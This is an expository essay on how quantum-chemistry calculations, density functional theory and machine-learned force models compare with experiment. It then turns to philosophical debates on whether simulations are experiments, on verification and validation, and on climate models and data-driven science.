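A molecule with lower energy takes more energy to split. A trial solution that errs towards high energy therefore underestimates the energy needed to split the molecule, so the true value for hydrogen should have been at least as large as the calculated one. The measured value was smaller. *Relativistic nonadiabatic corrections to the ground state of molecular hydrogen* (Czachorowski, 2019) reviews the possible explanations. One was an arithmetical error, but in 1968 Kołos and Wolniewicz recalculated with higher precision and a more flexible wave function and got 36,117.4, which made the disagreement very slightly worse. Another was that they had added small corrections for relativity, to which the principle that trial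 solutions err towards high energy does not strictly apply, but those corrections were about ten times smaller than the gap.

That left the measurement to check. Light with a wavelength just under 850 ångströms splits the molecule into one ordinary atom and one excited atom. The threshold lies near 118,377 cm⁻¹, and subtracting the 82,259 needed to excite the atom leaves a dissociation energy of about 36,118. The threshold is hard to see among the many absorption lines. Herzberg took new spectra with a larger spectrograph and cooled the gas to liquid-nitrogen temperature, which removes many of those lines. In *The dissociation energy of the hydrogen molecule* (1970) he reported that overlapping lines and poor resolution had affected the earlier work more than anyone had suspected. Even the new spectra of ordinary hydrogen gave only an upper and a lower bound, and he thought the upper one,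 36,118.3, was probably close to the truth. Molecules containing deuterium, the heavier form of hydrogen, gave clear thresholds that agreed with the theory much better than the old ones had. In the same year, William Stwalley independently obtained 36,118.6, with an uncertainty of 0.5.

The calculation won because theorists knew in advance which direction its errors could take. In a later disagreement, the theory was at fault. In 2017 theorists recalculated one of the relativistic corrections, and the predicted value moved from 36,118.0691 to 36,118.0678, away from the measured value of 36,118.0696. Theorists had neglected the combined effect of relativity and the motion of the nuclei because they underestimated it. When Czachorowski calculated this effect, the prediction agreed with the measurement again. The best calculated and measured values now differ by less than one part in a billion.

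### Methylene

The second case was a longer argument about a harder molecule, methylene, which is a carbon atom with two hydrogen atoms attached. Methylene is so reactive that it lasted about ten millionths of a second in Herzberg's apparatus, and finding its spectrum took him almost two decades. Herzberg (1971) described the search in his Nobel lecture, *Spectroscopic Studies of Molecular Structure*. In the early 1940s he had attributed a group of lines in the light of comets to methylene, and had produced the same lines by passing an electric discharge through methane. In 1949 Monfils and Boris Rosen repeated the experiment with deuterium in place of hydrogen. The lines didn't shift, so the molecule could not contain hydrogen. It turned out to be a chain of three carbon atoms.

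Herzberg's group found the real spectrum of methylene about ten years later, when they used a flash of light to break up diazomethane, an explosive compound they had avoided until other sources failed. The lines had the simple pattern of a straight molecule. A bent one should have shown several extra groups of lines. Nobody saw them, so Herzberg concluded that methylene in its lowest state was straight, or nearly so.

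In 1960 S. Francis Boys and J. M. Foster calculated that methylene was bent. According to a teaching handout on the case, *Electron Wavefunctions* (Jónsson, 2008), some people cited their result as a clear sign of how hard it was to make such calculations accurate enough. The doubters had a reason that they had lacked with hydrogen. The variational principle guarantees that the calculated energies of the bent and straight molecules are both too high, but it guarantees nothing about the difference between them, which determines the shape.

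In 1970 Charles Bender and Henry Schaefer published a better calculation, which again gave a bent shape for methylene. Experiments that year using electron spin resonance, which detects how unpaired electrons respond to a magnetic field, also indicated a bend. In his lecture Herzberg accepted the new shape, citing the magnetic evidence. He suggested that the missing lines were absent because the states that should produce them might fall apart too quickly to leave sharp lines. Claesson's *Award ceremony speech*, which presented Herzberg for the prize in December 1971, still described methylene as linear in its ground state.

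In 1972 Schaefer and his co-workers calculated the angle as 134 degrees, plus or minus 2, and the best recent calculations give 133.9. Their calculation was right first, but only an independent experiment persuaded the leading experimenter. Much the same happened with the energy gap between methylene's lowest state and the next one, in which two electrons have opposite spins. Experiments gave values from 2 to 20 kilocalories per mole. Early calculations gave 11.5, which many scientists did not take seriously. The accepted value is now 9.0.

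### Density functional theory

Calculations this careful were out of reach for molecules of ordinary size. Most chemists instead adopted a method that replaces the wave function with the much simpler electron density n(r), the average number of electrons per unit volume at each point in space. For water, the wave function depends on 30 coordinates and the density on three.

In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that this is enough in principle. The density of a molecule in its lowest state fixes its energy, so there must be a rule, or *functional*, that turns the one into the other. Their proof doesn't provide the rule. A year later Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham split it into parts:

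E[n] = T_s[n] + ∫ v(r) n(r) dr + ½ ∬ n(r) n(r′)/|r − r′| dr dr′ + E_xc[n]

T_s is the energy of motion of imaginary electrons that do not interact with one another but have the same density as the real ones. The second term is the electrons' attraction to the nuclei, and the third is the electron cloud's repulsion of itself. A computer can calculate all three. The last term, the exchange-correlation energy, contains everything else, and nobody knows its exact form.

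If we have some formula for E_xc, the rest is routine. The program guesses a density, works out the resulting forces on the imaginary electrons, solves an equation for each electron separately, and adds up the results to get a new density. It repeats these steps until the density stops changing. The calculation takes a modest amount of computing, and its accuracy depends on the formula for E_xc.

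The oldest formula, the local density approximation, treats each small region of a molecule as if it belonged to an endless uniform gas of electrons with the same density. Theory gives the exchange energy of such a gas exactly. The standard values for its correlation energy come from Monte Carlo simulations that David Ceperley and Berni Alder ran in 1980.

The hydrogen atom is a good test because its single electron has no other electron to repel. The third term of the formula makes the electron's cloud repel itself, which adds 0.3125 hartrees to the energy, and the exact E_xc has to cancel this. The local formula for exchange gives −0.268 hartrees, leaving 0.045 hartrees (28 kilocalories per mole) uncancelled. The correlation part should be zero, because there is no second electron, but the local formula gives −0.022 hartrees, which happens to cancel about half of the remaining error.

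Theorists know of about twenty mathematical properties of the exact term, such as the cancellation in one-electron systems, and one school builds its formulas to satisfy as many as possible. Its formulas include PBE (1996), which also uses the slope of the density, and SCAN (2015), which adds a measure of the electrons' energy of motion at each point. Another school starts with a flexible formula and fits its constants. B3LYP, for years the most widely used functional in chemistry, blends Hartree-Fock exchange with several density formulas in proportions set by three constants, 0.20, 0.72 and 0.81. Axel Becke had fitted these in 1993 to measured properties of small atoms and molecules, including 56 energies for breaking molecules into atoms. B3LYP is therefore semi-empirical in the sense used here, like Hückel's method, but with far more theory around the fitted numbers.

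Kaplan, Levy and Perdew (2022), in *Predictive Power of the Exact Constraints and Appropriate Norms*, defend the first school. They argue that each exact property a formula satisfies makes it more reliable across all systems of electrons, including ones no chemist has tested, while a formula fitted to bonded molecules interpolates among them and may fail on anything unlike them. Perdew is not a neutral judge, since he helped to design PBE and SCAN. Fitted formulas often do better on molecules like those in the fit, but the argument does not depend on their performance there.

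### Better energies, worse densities

A functional can be tested on its densities as well as its energies. In a 2017 paper in *Science*, Michael Medvedev and four colleagues, including Perdew, calculated the densities of 14 atoms and ions with 128 functionals and compared them with nearly exact ones. Until the early 2000s, new functionals had on the whole produced increasingly accurate densities. After that the trend reversed, which Medvedev's group blamed on heavily fitted functionals that had gained flexibility at the expense of physical rigour. They wrote that density functional theory was straying from the path toward the exact functional.

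Kepp (2017), in *Density Functional Theory is Not Straying from the Path*, objected that the charge was too general. The nine functionals that strayed came from a single research group and almost all dated from 2011 and 2012, while the only two from 2014 and 2015 were on the path. He also questioned the choice of test systems, since six of the 14 had only two electrons. Hartree-Fock, which leaves out correlation, had an average density error of 0.92 on the study's scale, but 1.81 without those six. Many of the errors also lay close to the nucleus of small, highly compressed ions, where it is unclear whether they matter to chemistry. Kepp later added, in *Energy vs. density on paths toward more exact density functionals* (2017), that progress toward the exact functional need not reduce both energy and density errors at every step.

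Kepp's objections narrow the finding a good deal, but they don't remove the puzzle of how energies can improve while densities get worse. *Improving results by improving densities* (2022) describes a way of splitting the error that helps here. Write E and n for the exact functional and density, and Ẽ and ñ for the approximate ones. Then

Ẽ[ñ] − E[n] = (Ẽ[n] − E[n]) + (Ẽ[ñ] − Ẽ[n])

The first bracket is the formula's error at the correct density, and the second is the extra error from using the wrong density. Because the program looks for the density with the lowest energy, the second bracket can never be positive. If the first is positive, the two partly cancel, and fitting constants to energies alone will favor values that produce this cancellation.

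Energies are also a weak guide to densities. An energy curve is almost flat near its lowest point, so the second bracket shrinks with the square of the density error. A density error ten times smaller makes the bracket a hundred times smaller, and what remains has little effect on a fit to energies.

In most ordinary molecules the standard densities are accurate enough for this not to matter. Stretched bonds are a well-known exception. When two different atoms move apart, each must end up with a whole number of electrons, and the exact energy has a sharp corner at each whole number. Common approximations are smooth there, so they can come close to the right energy and still have the wrong slope. The slope determines where the electrons go, so the calculation wrongly leaves a fractional number of electrons on each atom.

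### Functionals learned by neural networks

Chemists next replaced the formula and its few constants with a neural network, a learned model with many thousands of adjustable numbers. DeepMind's DM21, published in 2021, addressed the problem of stretched bonds. DeepMind trained it on molecular energies and, to build in an exact property, on imaginary atoms with fractional numbers of electrons, for which theory gives the correct answer. DM21 did very well on the standard tests of molecules made from light elements. In 2024 Heng Zhao, Tim Gould and Stefan Vuckovic reported that it did not carry over to the chemistry of transition metals such as iron, where the repeated adjustment of the density often failed to settle. Microsoft's Skala, from 2025, used much more data from computationally demanding wave-function calculations, and reduced errors in the energy needed to break small molecules into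 atoms to about 1 kilocalorie per mole.

The 2017 dispute also bears on these functionals, since their developers train them mainly on energies. *Density Constraints Overcome the Energy-Density Trade-Off in Exchange-Correlation Functionals* (October 2026) presents a way to train on accurate densities as well. Its algorithm avoids the search for a density that stops changing, which the program would normally have to repeat in full for each trial setting of the network. The training set had only 6 energies and 11 densities, and the test was to predict the energy needed to break each of 103 molecules into atoms.

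| Functional | Average energy error (kcal/mol) |
|---|---|
| PBE | 14.6 |
| Neural network using the same kind of information as PBE | 5.6 |
| SCAN | 3.7 |
| Neural network using the same kind of information as SCAN | 3.3 |

Both networks also had roughly half the density error of the functional they started from, which is good evidence that fitting need not trade one kind of accuracy for the other. But energies improved only slightly over SCAN, perhaps because SCAN already satisfies so many exact conditions, and the remaining error of 3.3 kilocalories is still well above the 1 kilocalorie that chemists want. Earlier attempts to include densities in the fitting also used little data, at most 21 molecules and 26 energies in the examples the paper lists. Nobody has yet used accurate densities to train a functional on the large energy databases.

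### Learned force models

Even density functional theory is too slow for many questions, such as how a liquid flows or a protein folds, because simulating moving atoms requires calculating the force on every atom at every tiny time step. A learned force model, also called a machine-learned interatomic potential, replaces the quantum calculation at each step. Smidt describes these models as nearly as accurate as density functional theory and orders of magnitude faster. They allow simulations thousands of times larger or longer than before.

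Most machine-learned potentials use a neural network to calculate an energy for each atom from the positions and types of its neighbours within a few ångströms, then add these energies up. The force on an atom is the rate at which the total energy falls as the atom moves, so the same network supplies both energy and forces. Many designs have physics built in, so that rotating a molecule or relabelling two identical atoms leaves the energy unchanged, whatever the training examples were. The examples come from density functional theory, and a single calculation on a hundred atoms gives one energy and 300 force components.

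The training sets have grown very large. OMol25, which Meta and its partners released in 2025, contains more than 100 million calculations on molecules and clusters of up to 350 atoms, covering 83 elements. Gaps in such collections cause errors in the models trained on them. Several general models for crystals were trained mostly on atoms close to their resting positions. They underestimate the forces on atoms far from those positions, so they predict that materials are softer than they are.

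They also inherit the errors of the calculations. Suppose that PBE overestimates the energy of a certain molecule's bonds by 14.6 kilocalories per mole, its average error in the test above. A force model that reproduces PBE to within 1 kilocalorie will then be wrong by between 13.6 and 15.6. Its developers, who check it against PBE calculations held back from training, will see an error of at most 1 kilocalorie. More PBE training data can bring the model closer to PBE but can't correct the error in PBE itself.

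An error of this sort can become large enough for anyone to notice. In 2009 Soohaeng Yoo, Xiao Cheng Zeng and Sotiris Xantheas calculated the melting point of ice with PBE and got about 417 kelvin, or 144 degrees Celsius. A force model that learned PBE perfectly would predict that ice stays solid in boiling water. Running the calculation again with different software would not expose the fault. Smidt cites a large comparison in which independent density functional theory programs agreed to within a few thousandths of an electronvolt per atom. That agreement confirms that the programs solve the same equations correctly, but not that those equations suit ice.

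Colombo (2026), in *The seduction of correlation*, warns that data "are never neutral" because they carry the assumptions of the methods that produced them. For force models, we can identify those assumptions exactly. The functional used to compute OMol25, ωB97M-V, has 12 fitted constants, which its designers chose by comparing candidate formulas against thousands of reference energies, most of them from more accurate wave-function calculations. Those constants influence all 100 million examples in OMol25, and therefore every force that a model trained on them predicts. Users of the model cannot adjust the constants as a chemist could adjust Hückel's β after measuring a new molecule.

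They can, however, train the model further on more accurate calculations. In 2019 researchers trained a force model called ANI-1ccx on about five million density functional theory calculations, then retrained part of the network on about half a million of coupled-cluster quality. The density functional calculations, which take less computing time, gave the model the general shape of the energies, and the coupled-cluster ones corrected their values. The retrained model predicted reaction energies more accurately than the functional used for most of its training examples.

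## Is running a simulation a kind of experiment?

Chemists test their faster methods against coupled-cluster calculations much as they would against measurements, and in the 1960s a calculation of the hydrogen molecule proved more accurate than the best spectroscopic measurement. One explanation for why calculations can take the place of laboratory work is that running a simulation is an experiment. Philosophers have argued since the 1990s about whether this is true and whether it matters.

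The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two claims about computer simulations. The *identity thesis* is that they are literally experiments. The *epistemological dependence thesis* is that if they were experiments, that would be a good reason (in the weak form) or the only reason (in the strongest form) to believe what they indicate about the world. Anyone who accepts the strongest form but rejects the identity thesis has to conclude that simulations never support a hypothesis, which is hard to reconcile with astronomers' use of them to predict eclipses.

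### Norton and Suppe's conditions

Stephen Norton and Frederick Suppe argued for both theses in 2001, in a defence of atmospheric modelling against sceptics. They wrote that simulation modelling "is just another form of experimentation", a claim that *Are computer simulations experiments?* (Beisbart 2018) quotes and disputes. Norton and Suppe pointed out that experimenters also depend on models, since they need one to infer a fact about the thing measured from an instrument's reading. They then set out formal relations that must hold between the real system, a detailed "base" model of it, and a computer running a simplified, or "lumped", version of that model. When these relations hold, the computer's states track the system's, and scientists can use the computer to detect what the system does.

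The lumping is the hard part, because simplifying the detailed state and then running the program for one step has to give the same result as letting the detailed state develop for one step and then simplifying it. Suppose an atmospheric model stores a single average humidity for each box of its grid. One box has a humidity of 80 per cent throughout. In another, half the air is at 60 per cent and half is at 100. The second box has cloud over half its area, so it reflects more sunlight, and an hour later the boxes will differ. Since both started with the same average, no rule that uses only the average can predict both correctly.

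The encyclopedia's objection is that real simulations seldom meet Norton and Suppe's strict conditions. For example, modellers represent humidity with a parametrization, a simple formula that aims to be right on average. The conditions nearly hold for the solar system, because a planet is nearly a sphere and a sphere's gravity acts as if all its mass were at the centre. But astronomers trust a simulation of the planets because of the law of gravity, the accuracy of the arithmetic and a long record of correct predictions. Calling the run an experiment would add nothing to these reasons, which counts against the strongest dependence thesis.

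### What does the simulator manipulate?

According to Beisbart, people experiment on a thing only if they intervene on it, observe it, and do both to learn how it reacts. In a simulation, the thing could be the computer or the system that the program represents.

The philosopher Wendy Parker argues that a simulation study is an experiment on a programmed digital computer, a physical object that somebody sets up and then watches. Beisbart replies that people who run simulations hardly ever observe the computer. A scientist who reads "1.2" on a printout learns the surface temperature of a simulated star and usually knows nothing about the state of any circuit. On a shared network, the scientist may not even know which computer ran the program. Engineers do observe the computer when they run programs to test a processor's arithmetic, but the thesis that simulations are experiments is supposed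 to cover every simulation.

It is even harder to say that simulators intervene on the target, which may be the early universe or the climate of 2100. Beisbart adds that a simulator has too much control to be experimenting. An experimenter fixes the conditions but not how nature responds, while a programmer also fixes the rules that produce the response. He concludes that simulations often *model* possible experiments. A cosmologist who changes the initial distribution of matter and reruns the program does to a model what an experimenter would do to a real universe if that were possible. This explains most of the resemblance between simulation and experiment without broadening the meaning of "experiment".

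In 1999, Nigel Gilbert and Klaus Troitzsch had drawn a simpler distinction, in which an experimenter controls the actual object of interest and a simulator controls a model of it. Francesco Guala, Parker and others objected that experimenters often work on stand-ins too. Toxicologists give drugs to rats to learn about people, and the inference can go badly wrong. Thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, has little such effect in rats. Both methods therefore need an argument that their results also hold for the thing of interest, a property philosophers call *external validity*.

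### Shared material

Mary Morgan, a historian and philosopher of economics, argued that experiments and simulations differ in their materials. A rat and a person are both made of mammalian cells, whereas a simulated person shares only a formal pattern with a real one. Morgan and Guala argued that shared material makes inferences from experiments stronger than those from simulations.

Parker accepted that similarity matters but denied that it has to be similarity of material. For example, engineers can study the air flow around a car with a small model. The flow has the same pattern at both scales only if the ratio vL/ν is the same, where v is the speed, L the length and ν a measure of how readily the fluid's internal friction damps its motion. For a car moving at 15 metres per second, a one-tenth model in air would need 150 metres per second, fast enough for the air to compress noticeably,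 which spoils the comparison. Water has a ν about fifteen times smaller than that of air, so the same model in water needs only 10 metres per second and gives a better test, even though water is a different material from air.

The engineers can do this because they know which properties matter. Morgan's point is stronger when nobody knows this. A rat has its whole biochemistry, including the parts nobody has discovered, while a program contains only what people have put into it. This suggests that the advantage of real material shrinks as theory improves. Parker's own example fits this pattern, since the best simulations of the solar system represent the planets' orbits better than any laboratory experiment could.

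### Surprise

Morgan also argued that experiments can surprise scientists in a way that simulations cannot, because the person who builds a simulation has put in everything the result depends on. Emily Parke objected in 2014 that simulations often surprise people. Nobody can work out all the consequences of a program in advance, and many users did not write the code they run. In the simulated Fermi-Pasta-Ulam-Tsingou chain, the energy returned to where it started, which astonished people who had chosen every force in it. Parke also thought that a scientist's state of mind was a poor basis for distinguishing methods.

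Adrian Currie repaired Morgan's argument in 2017 by defining surprise as a kind of progress in knowledge that comes from bringing theoretical ideas into contact with the world, rather than as a feeling. Physicists learned something new from the chain, but only about equations they already had. The deuterium test of the comet lines, however, showed that Herzberg's molecule was not methylene, which no calculation that assumed methylene could have shown.

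### Monte Carlo runs as arguments

Beisbart and Norton (2012) argue in *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments* that the knowledge in a simulation comes entirely from its assumptions. (This is John Norton, not Suppe's co-author.) They hold that people learn about the world either by discovery, which requires new contact with it, or by inference, which transforms what they already know in a way that preserves its truth or at least its probability.

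Monte Carlo runs are the hardest case for the view that simulations are not experiments, because nobody can predict a random number and a coin toss looks like a small experiment. Beisbart and Norton reply that the scientist learns nothing about the coin, because a Geiger counter, a roulette wheel or a few lines of code would serve equally well, provided the numbers follow the distribution the scientist specified beforehand.

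They illustrate this with the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000. Adding them in a random order gives the same total as adding them in sequence. A quicker method is to draw 10,000 of them at random, add those and multiply the result by 100. The answer will probably be within 1.15 per cent of the true total, 500,000,500,000, and a theorem in statistics explains why. A Monte Carlo run therefore contains two arguments, the long calculation and a shorter one showing that its answer is probably close to the right one.

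One objection to treating simulations as arguments is that people can follow an argument but can't follow a billion steps of arithmetic. Beisbart and Norton reply that an argument doesn't have to be comprehensible to humans. They cite Thomas Hales's proof of the densest way to stack spheres, which involved about 100,000 computer-solved problems. Twelve referees spent four years on the proof but couldn't certify every part, though a computer program has since checked all of it. *Why computer simulations are not inferences* grants that simulations respect the logic of deductive arguments, but holds that scientists use them and learn from them differently. It proposes calling them surrogate experiments, which scientists knowingly carry out on the wrong kind of object.

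Beisbart and Norton seem right about the source of the knowledge, and their view explains how a simulation can be informative without being a discovery. However, it relies heavily on the shorter argument. A theorem guarantees accuracy for the sum of a million numbers, but there is no such theorem for a simulated thunderstorm, where the case for trusting the result combines mathematics, experience and comparison with real storms.

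### Particle physics and instruments

Margaret Morrison argued that much of what physicists call experiment resembles simulation. After a detector records its signals, physicists spend most of their effort adjusting parameters, running models and comparing the results. Anyone who thinks such work can't yield knowledge of the world has to say the same about particle physics.

This is a good argument against treating simulation as second-rate, but simulation still differs from experiment. The theory behind the Higgs boson did not determine the particle's mass, so physicists simulated what their detectors would record for many possible masses. These simulations were necessary, but only real collisions could show which mass was right, about 133 times that of a hydrogen atom's nucleus.

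In a 2023 book, Ramón Alvarado argues that a simulation is an instrument, like a microscope, rather than a model or an experiment. Unlike a model, which can exist on paper, a simulation has to run on a machine. An experiment has a purpose and a design, and a simulation is one of the tools scientists use to carry it out. Sound optical theory isn't enough to make a microscope trustworthy, so its makers test it, find out how it fails and correct it. Alvarado holds that a simulation, likewise, isn't reliable just because the theory or the experts behind it are.

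Comparing a simulation to a microscope is useful but has limits. A microscope receives light from the specimen, but a simulation of a thunderstorm receives nothing from the storm unless somebody feeds in observations, as weather forecasters do. Instrument makers also calibrate on objects whose properties they know independently, while people who run simulations often have no such object for the system they are studying.

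### Downward, motley and autonomous

In 2001 Eric Winsberg described knowledge from simulation as *downward*, *motley* and *autonomous*. It is downward because it starts from accepted theory and works towards particular cases, whereas philosophers of science had mostly studied how evidence supports theories. It is motley because the result also depends on parametrizations, approximations, deliberate falsehoods, code libraries and a lot of trial and error. It is autonomous because researchers usually use simulations where observations are scarce, so they can't justify a result just by comparing it with the facts. Winsberg concluded that philosophers still had to develop an epistemology of simulation, a theory of what justifies believing its results.

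Frigg and Reiss, in *The Philosophy of Simulation*, replied to Winsberg that scientific models were downward, motley and autonomous before scientists had computers. Theory never completely determines a model, and models solved by hand often contain fudge factors, as does the one that treats an atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid. They also denied that these features are any reason to believe a result. Some economic models of the business cycle have all three, and many economists do not trust them. A future epistemology may have to explain Winsberg's features, but in their view it would have to explain them for ordinary models too.

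Winsberg answered that the novelty lay in having all the features at once. The nuclear model is motley, for instance, but physicists can check it against many measured masses, so it isn't autonomous. This answer is better than it may look, but it doesn't quite succeed. In the 1920s the astronomer Arthur Eddington worked out the conditions inside the sun from the laws of gravity, gases and radiation, adding some convenient assumptions about how the interior absorbs radiation and what it consists of. Nobody could observe the centre, so his calculation had all of Winsberg's features, and it needed no electronic computer. Computers did not create this situation, but they made it common in many sciences, which is a good reason for philosophers to study it.

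Durán (2019), in *Computer simulations in science and engineering*, takes a middle position. He agrees with Frigg and Reiss that a new method doesn't require us to rewrite the philosophy of science, but thinks a method is novel enough if it gives old problems a new meaning.

### Verification and validation

Frigg and Reiss also argued by dividing the question of reliability in two. The first question is whether the computer's answer is close to the true solution of the equations, which they regard as pure mathematics. The second is whether the equations represent the real system correctly, which is an old problem about models. If every worry about simulation belongs to one question or the other, none of them is new.

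Engineers make the same division and call its parts *verification* and *validation*. Verification means checking that a program solves its equations correctly. It includes looking for mistakes in the code and estimating the error from cutting time and space into steps. When the exact solution is known for a special case, the programmer can compare the program's answer with it, as Fermi and his colleagues did when they ran their chain with perfect springs. Otherwise the usual test is to make the steps smaller and check whether the answer approaches a fixed value.

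Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and always grows at a rate equal to its own size. The simplest simulation method adds the current rate times the step length at each step. After one unit of time, the simulated quantity reaches 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.594, with ten steps and 1.05²⁰, or about 2.653, with twenty. Halving the step roughly halves this method's error, so the change of 0.060 should be about half the error of the first answer. That puts the true value near 2.71, and it is 2.718. A programmer could make this estimate without knowing the exact solution.

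Validation means checking that the equations suit the real system, mainly by comparing results with observations. A calculation can pass verification and fail validation, as when PBE puts the melting point of ice above the boiling point of water. Naomi Oreskes and her co-authors argued in 1994 that "valid" belongs to logical arguments and that applying it to models of nature encourages too much confidence.

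Winsberg objects that scientists can't carry out the two checks separately in practice. Exact solutions are usually missing for the very cases that they want to simulate, and observations are too scarce to validate the equations on their own. They therefore test the equations and the method of solution together. Frigg and Reiss answer that the questions remain different even if scientists have to investigate them together, and that keeping them apart is useful. If the combination fits the data only because an error in the equations cancels an error in the calculation, it may fail when somebody applies it elsewhere.

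Frigg and Reiss do concede that simulation introduces a problem that is new to modelling. When a simulation disagrees with the data, the fault may lie in its assumptions, its calculation or both, whereas in a model that can be solved exactly, the fault must lie in the assumptions. Philosophers call this a Duhem problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem, who argued that experiments test hypotheses only in groups. After that concession, the two sides differ mainly over what should count as new.

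### The Arakawa operator

Winsberg's best example is the first simulation of the atmosphere's general circulation, which the meteorologist Norman Phillips ran in 1956. It produced realistic bands of wind, but after about four weeks of simulated time the energy of the flow grew wildly and the run broke down. Phillips later showed that the problem came from the grid, so smaller time steps would not fix it.

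The equations of air flow multiply one wave by another, which creates shorter waves. For example, multiplying a wave whose crests are three grid points apart by itself gives a wave with crests 1.5 points apart, which the grid cannot represent. At the grid points, this short wave has the same values (1, −0.5, −0.5, 1 and so on) as a wave with crests three points apart. The program therefore treats the new wave as the old one and feeds its energy back in. Over many steps, this false feedback can grow without limit.

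Akio Arakawa, working in Los Angeles, published a remedy in 1966. For a thin layer of air without friction, let ζ be the local spin of the air, or vorticity, and let ψ be a function whose slopes give the wind. The rate at which ζ changes at a given place can be written in three ways:

∂ψ/∂y · ∂ζ/∂x − ∂ψ/∂x · ∂ζ/∂y

∂/∂x (ζ ∂ψ/∂y) − ∂/∂y (ζ ∂ψ/∂x)

∂/∂y (ψ ∂ζ/∂x) − ∂/∂x (ψ ∂ζ/∂y)

These are equal in calculus but not on a grid, where the rule for differentiating a product holds only approximately. Arakawa found that the average of the three grid versions keeps both the total energy and the total of ζ² constant, which none of them does alone. A wave half as long carries four times as much ζ² for the same energy, so if both totals are fixed, the energy can't build up in the shortest waves. Runs that used the new formula stayed stable. The three versions of one equation behave differently in computation,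 which is another example of Humphreys's point about written form.

The philosopher Johannes Lenhard brought the case of Arakawa's formula into the debate. Küppers and Lenhard (2005) argue in *Validation of Simulation*, using cases from the natural sciences, that validating a simulation involves more than judging its numerical methods. Friction in the atmosphere constantly destroys kinetic energy, so a formula that conserves it looks physically false. Lenhard thinks Arakawa chose the formula because it successfully imitated the atmosphere's behaviour.

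Frigg and Reiss could answer that the frictionless equations conserve both totals, so the formula is simply a more faithful way of solving them, and modellers can add friction separately. That is partly right, but in the exact solution the flow draws vorticity into ever thinner threads, which soon become finer than the grid. The part of the flow that a grid can represent should therefore lose ζ², and Arakawa's formula keeps all of it. Modellers accepted the formula partly for its mathematics and partly because it gave long, stable runs that looked like weather. It is hard to say how far they were verifying it and how far validating it.

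In *Simulated Experiments* (2003), Winsberg argues that techniques like this one gain credibility of their own through use. He draws on Ian Hacking's view that experimental methods can outlast the theories of their day. If a technique has worked in many models, the next modeller has some reason to rely on it, though less reason if the new application differs from all the old ones.

### Climate models

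That weakness matters most for climate models, because nobody can check a forecast for 2100 until then or repeat the last century with different emissions. These models calculate the flow of air from established physics and the behaviour of clouds from parametrizations, and they use many numerical techniques with histories like Arakawa's.

The Duhem problem comes up routinely in this work. In the tropics, rain over the eastern Pacific falls mostly in one band north of the equator, but many models produce a second band to the south. RealClimate, a website run by climate scientists, uses this bias as an example of a definite error that is hard to trace to any particular mistake in concept or code.

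Agreement with observations can mislead too. As a simplification, suppose warming equals a model's sensitivity times the net heating from human activity, which is the effect of greenhouse gases minus the cooling from pollution particles. One model has a sensitivity of 0.4 and a net heating of 2 units, and another has 0.8 and 1. Both give 0.8 degrees of past warming, so we can't use the historical record to choose between them. If the net heating later reaches 4 units in both, they will predict 1.6 and 3.2 degrees. In 2007 Jeffrey Kiehl reported that real climate models with higher sensitivity tended to have weaker net heating over the twentieth century, which helps explain why they all reproduced that century's warming.

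Scientists respond by testing parts of a model as well as its overall output. RealClimate recommends comparisons that isolate single processes, since these come closest to revealing the cause of an error. The National Academies' workshop report *Improving the Scientific Foundation for Atmosphere-Land-Ocean Simulations* (2005) argues that people understand a complex model by relating it to simpler ones, so they need a hierarchy of models in which they can add or remove one complication at a time. In *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, O'Loughlin (2023) writes that scientists also trace errors by comparing models from different institutions. He thinks this practice shows that scientists have a working understanding of their models, which some philosophers have underrated, and suggests that the field would benefit from a shared repertoire of known errors.

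Parker wants such tests to be *severe*, a term she takes from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A test is severe if the model would probably have failed it had the hypothesis been false. Comparing a map of simulated temperatures with a map of real ones is rarely a severe test, because models with quite different faults could produce a similar map. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 allowed a better test. Its haze cooled the planet by about half a degree, and the air became drier, as theory predicts for cooler air. Water vapour is a greenhouse gas, so the drying should have added to the cooling. In 2002 Brian Soden and his colleagues simulated the eruption with and without this effect. The model matched the observed cooling when the effect was included, but produced much too little cooling when it was left out.

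This is strong evidence about water vapour, because a model that lacked the effect failed. The evidence came from the eruption, an event in the real atmosphere that no scientist caused, and the simulation made it possible to interpret. The eruption provides much less evidence about clouds, whose response to decades of warming is the main reason that models' predictions of the future differ. The models behind the 2021 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change predicted from 1.8 to 5.6 degrees of eventual warming if carbon dioxide doubles. The panel instead based its likely range of 2.5 to 4 degrees on combined evidence from individual processes, the recorded warming and the climates of the distant past.

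## Do models trained on data do without theory?

Climate modellers begin with physical laws and fill the gaps with parametrizations. Developers of a learned model can leave out the laws and begin with examples. Chris Anderson, then editor of the magazine *Wired*, concluded in his 2008 essay "The End of Theory" that science as a whole could do the same.

### Anderson and Breiman

Scientists learn not to trust a correlation until they have found a mechanism behind it, because it might be a coincidence. They therefore form a hypothesis, build a model and test it. Anderson thought very large data sets made this procedure obsolete. "With enough data, the numbers speak for themselves," he wrote. In *How scientists are brought back into science*, the philosopher Boon (2020) applies this view to the history of physics. If Boyle and Gay-Lussac had fed their gas measurements to a learning program,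 it would have given them a function for predicting new measurements. Nobody would have formulated the gas laws or needed the idea of a gas molecule.

The loss would have been practical too. The law PV = nRT has the same constant R for every thin gas, so one measurement of pressure, volume and temperature in a sealed vessel is enough to calculate n, the amount of gas. The law then gives the pressure at any other volume and temperature. Functions fitted separately to helium and oxygen can't predict the behavior of a gas that nobody has measured.

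Seven years before Anderson, the Berkeley statistician Leo Breiman made a narrower and better supported case. In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), he divided statisticians into two cultures. Those in the first, 98 per cent by his estimate, assume a formula for how nature produced the data, such as a straight line plus random noise, and draw conclusions from the fitted constants. Those in the second treat nature as a black box, look for any function that predicts its output, and judge that function by how well it predicts cases left out of the fit.

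Breiman complained that most statisticians drew conclusions about their formula, which might have little to do with nature. He once generated data in seven variables with a known amount of curvature, and the standard tests did not reject a straight-line formula until the curvature was extreme. He also noted that there are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30. Many of the best combinations will fit almost equally well, and each suggests a different account of which variables matter. Black-box methods often predicted better. On one set of breast cancer data, a single decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, misclassified 5.9 per cent of cases, while a "forest" of many trees that voted on each case misclassified 2.9 per cent.

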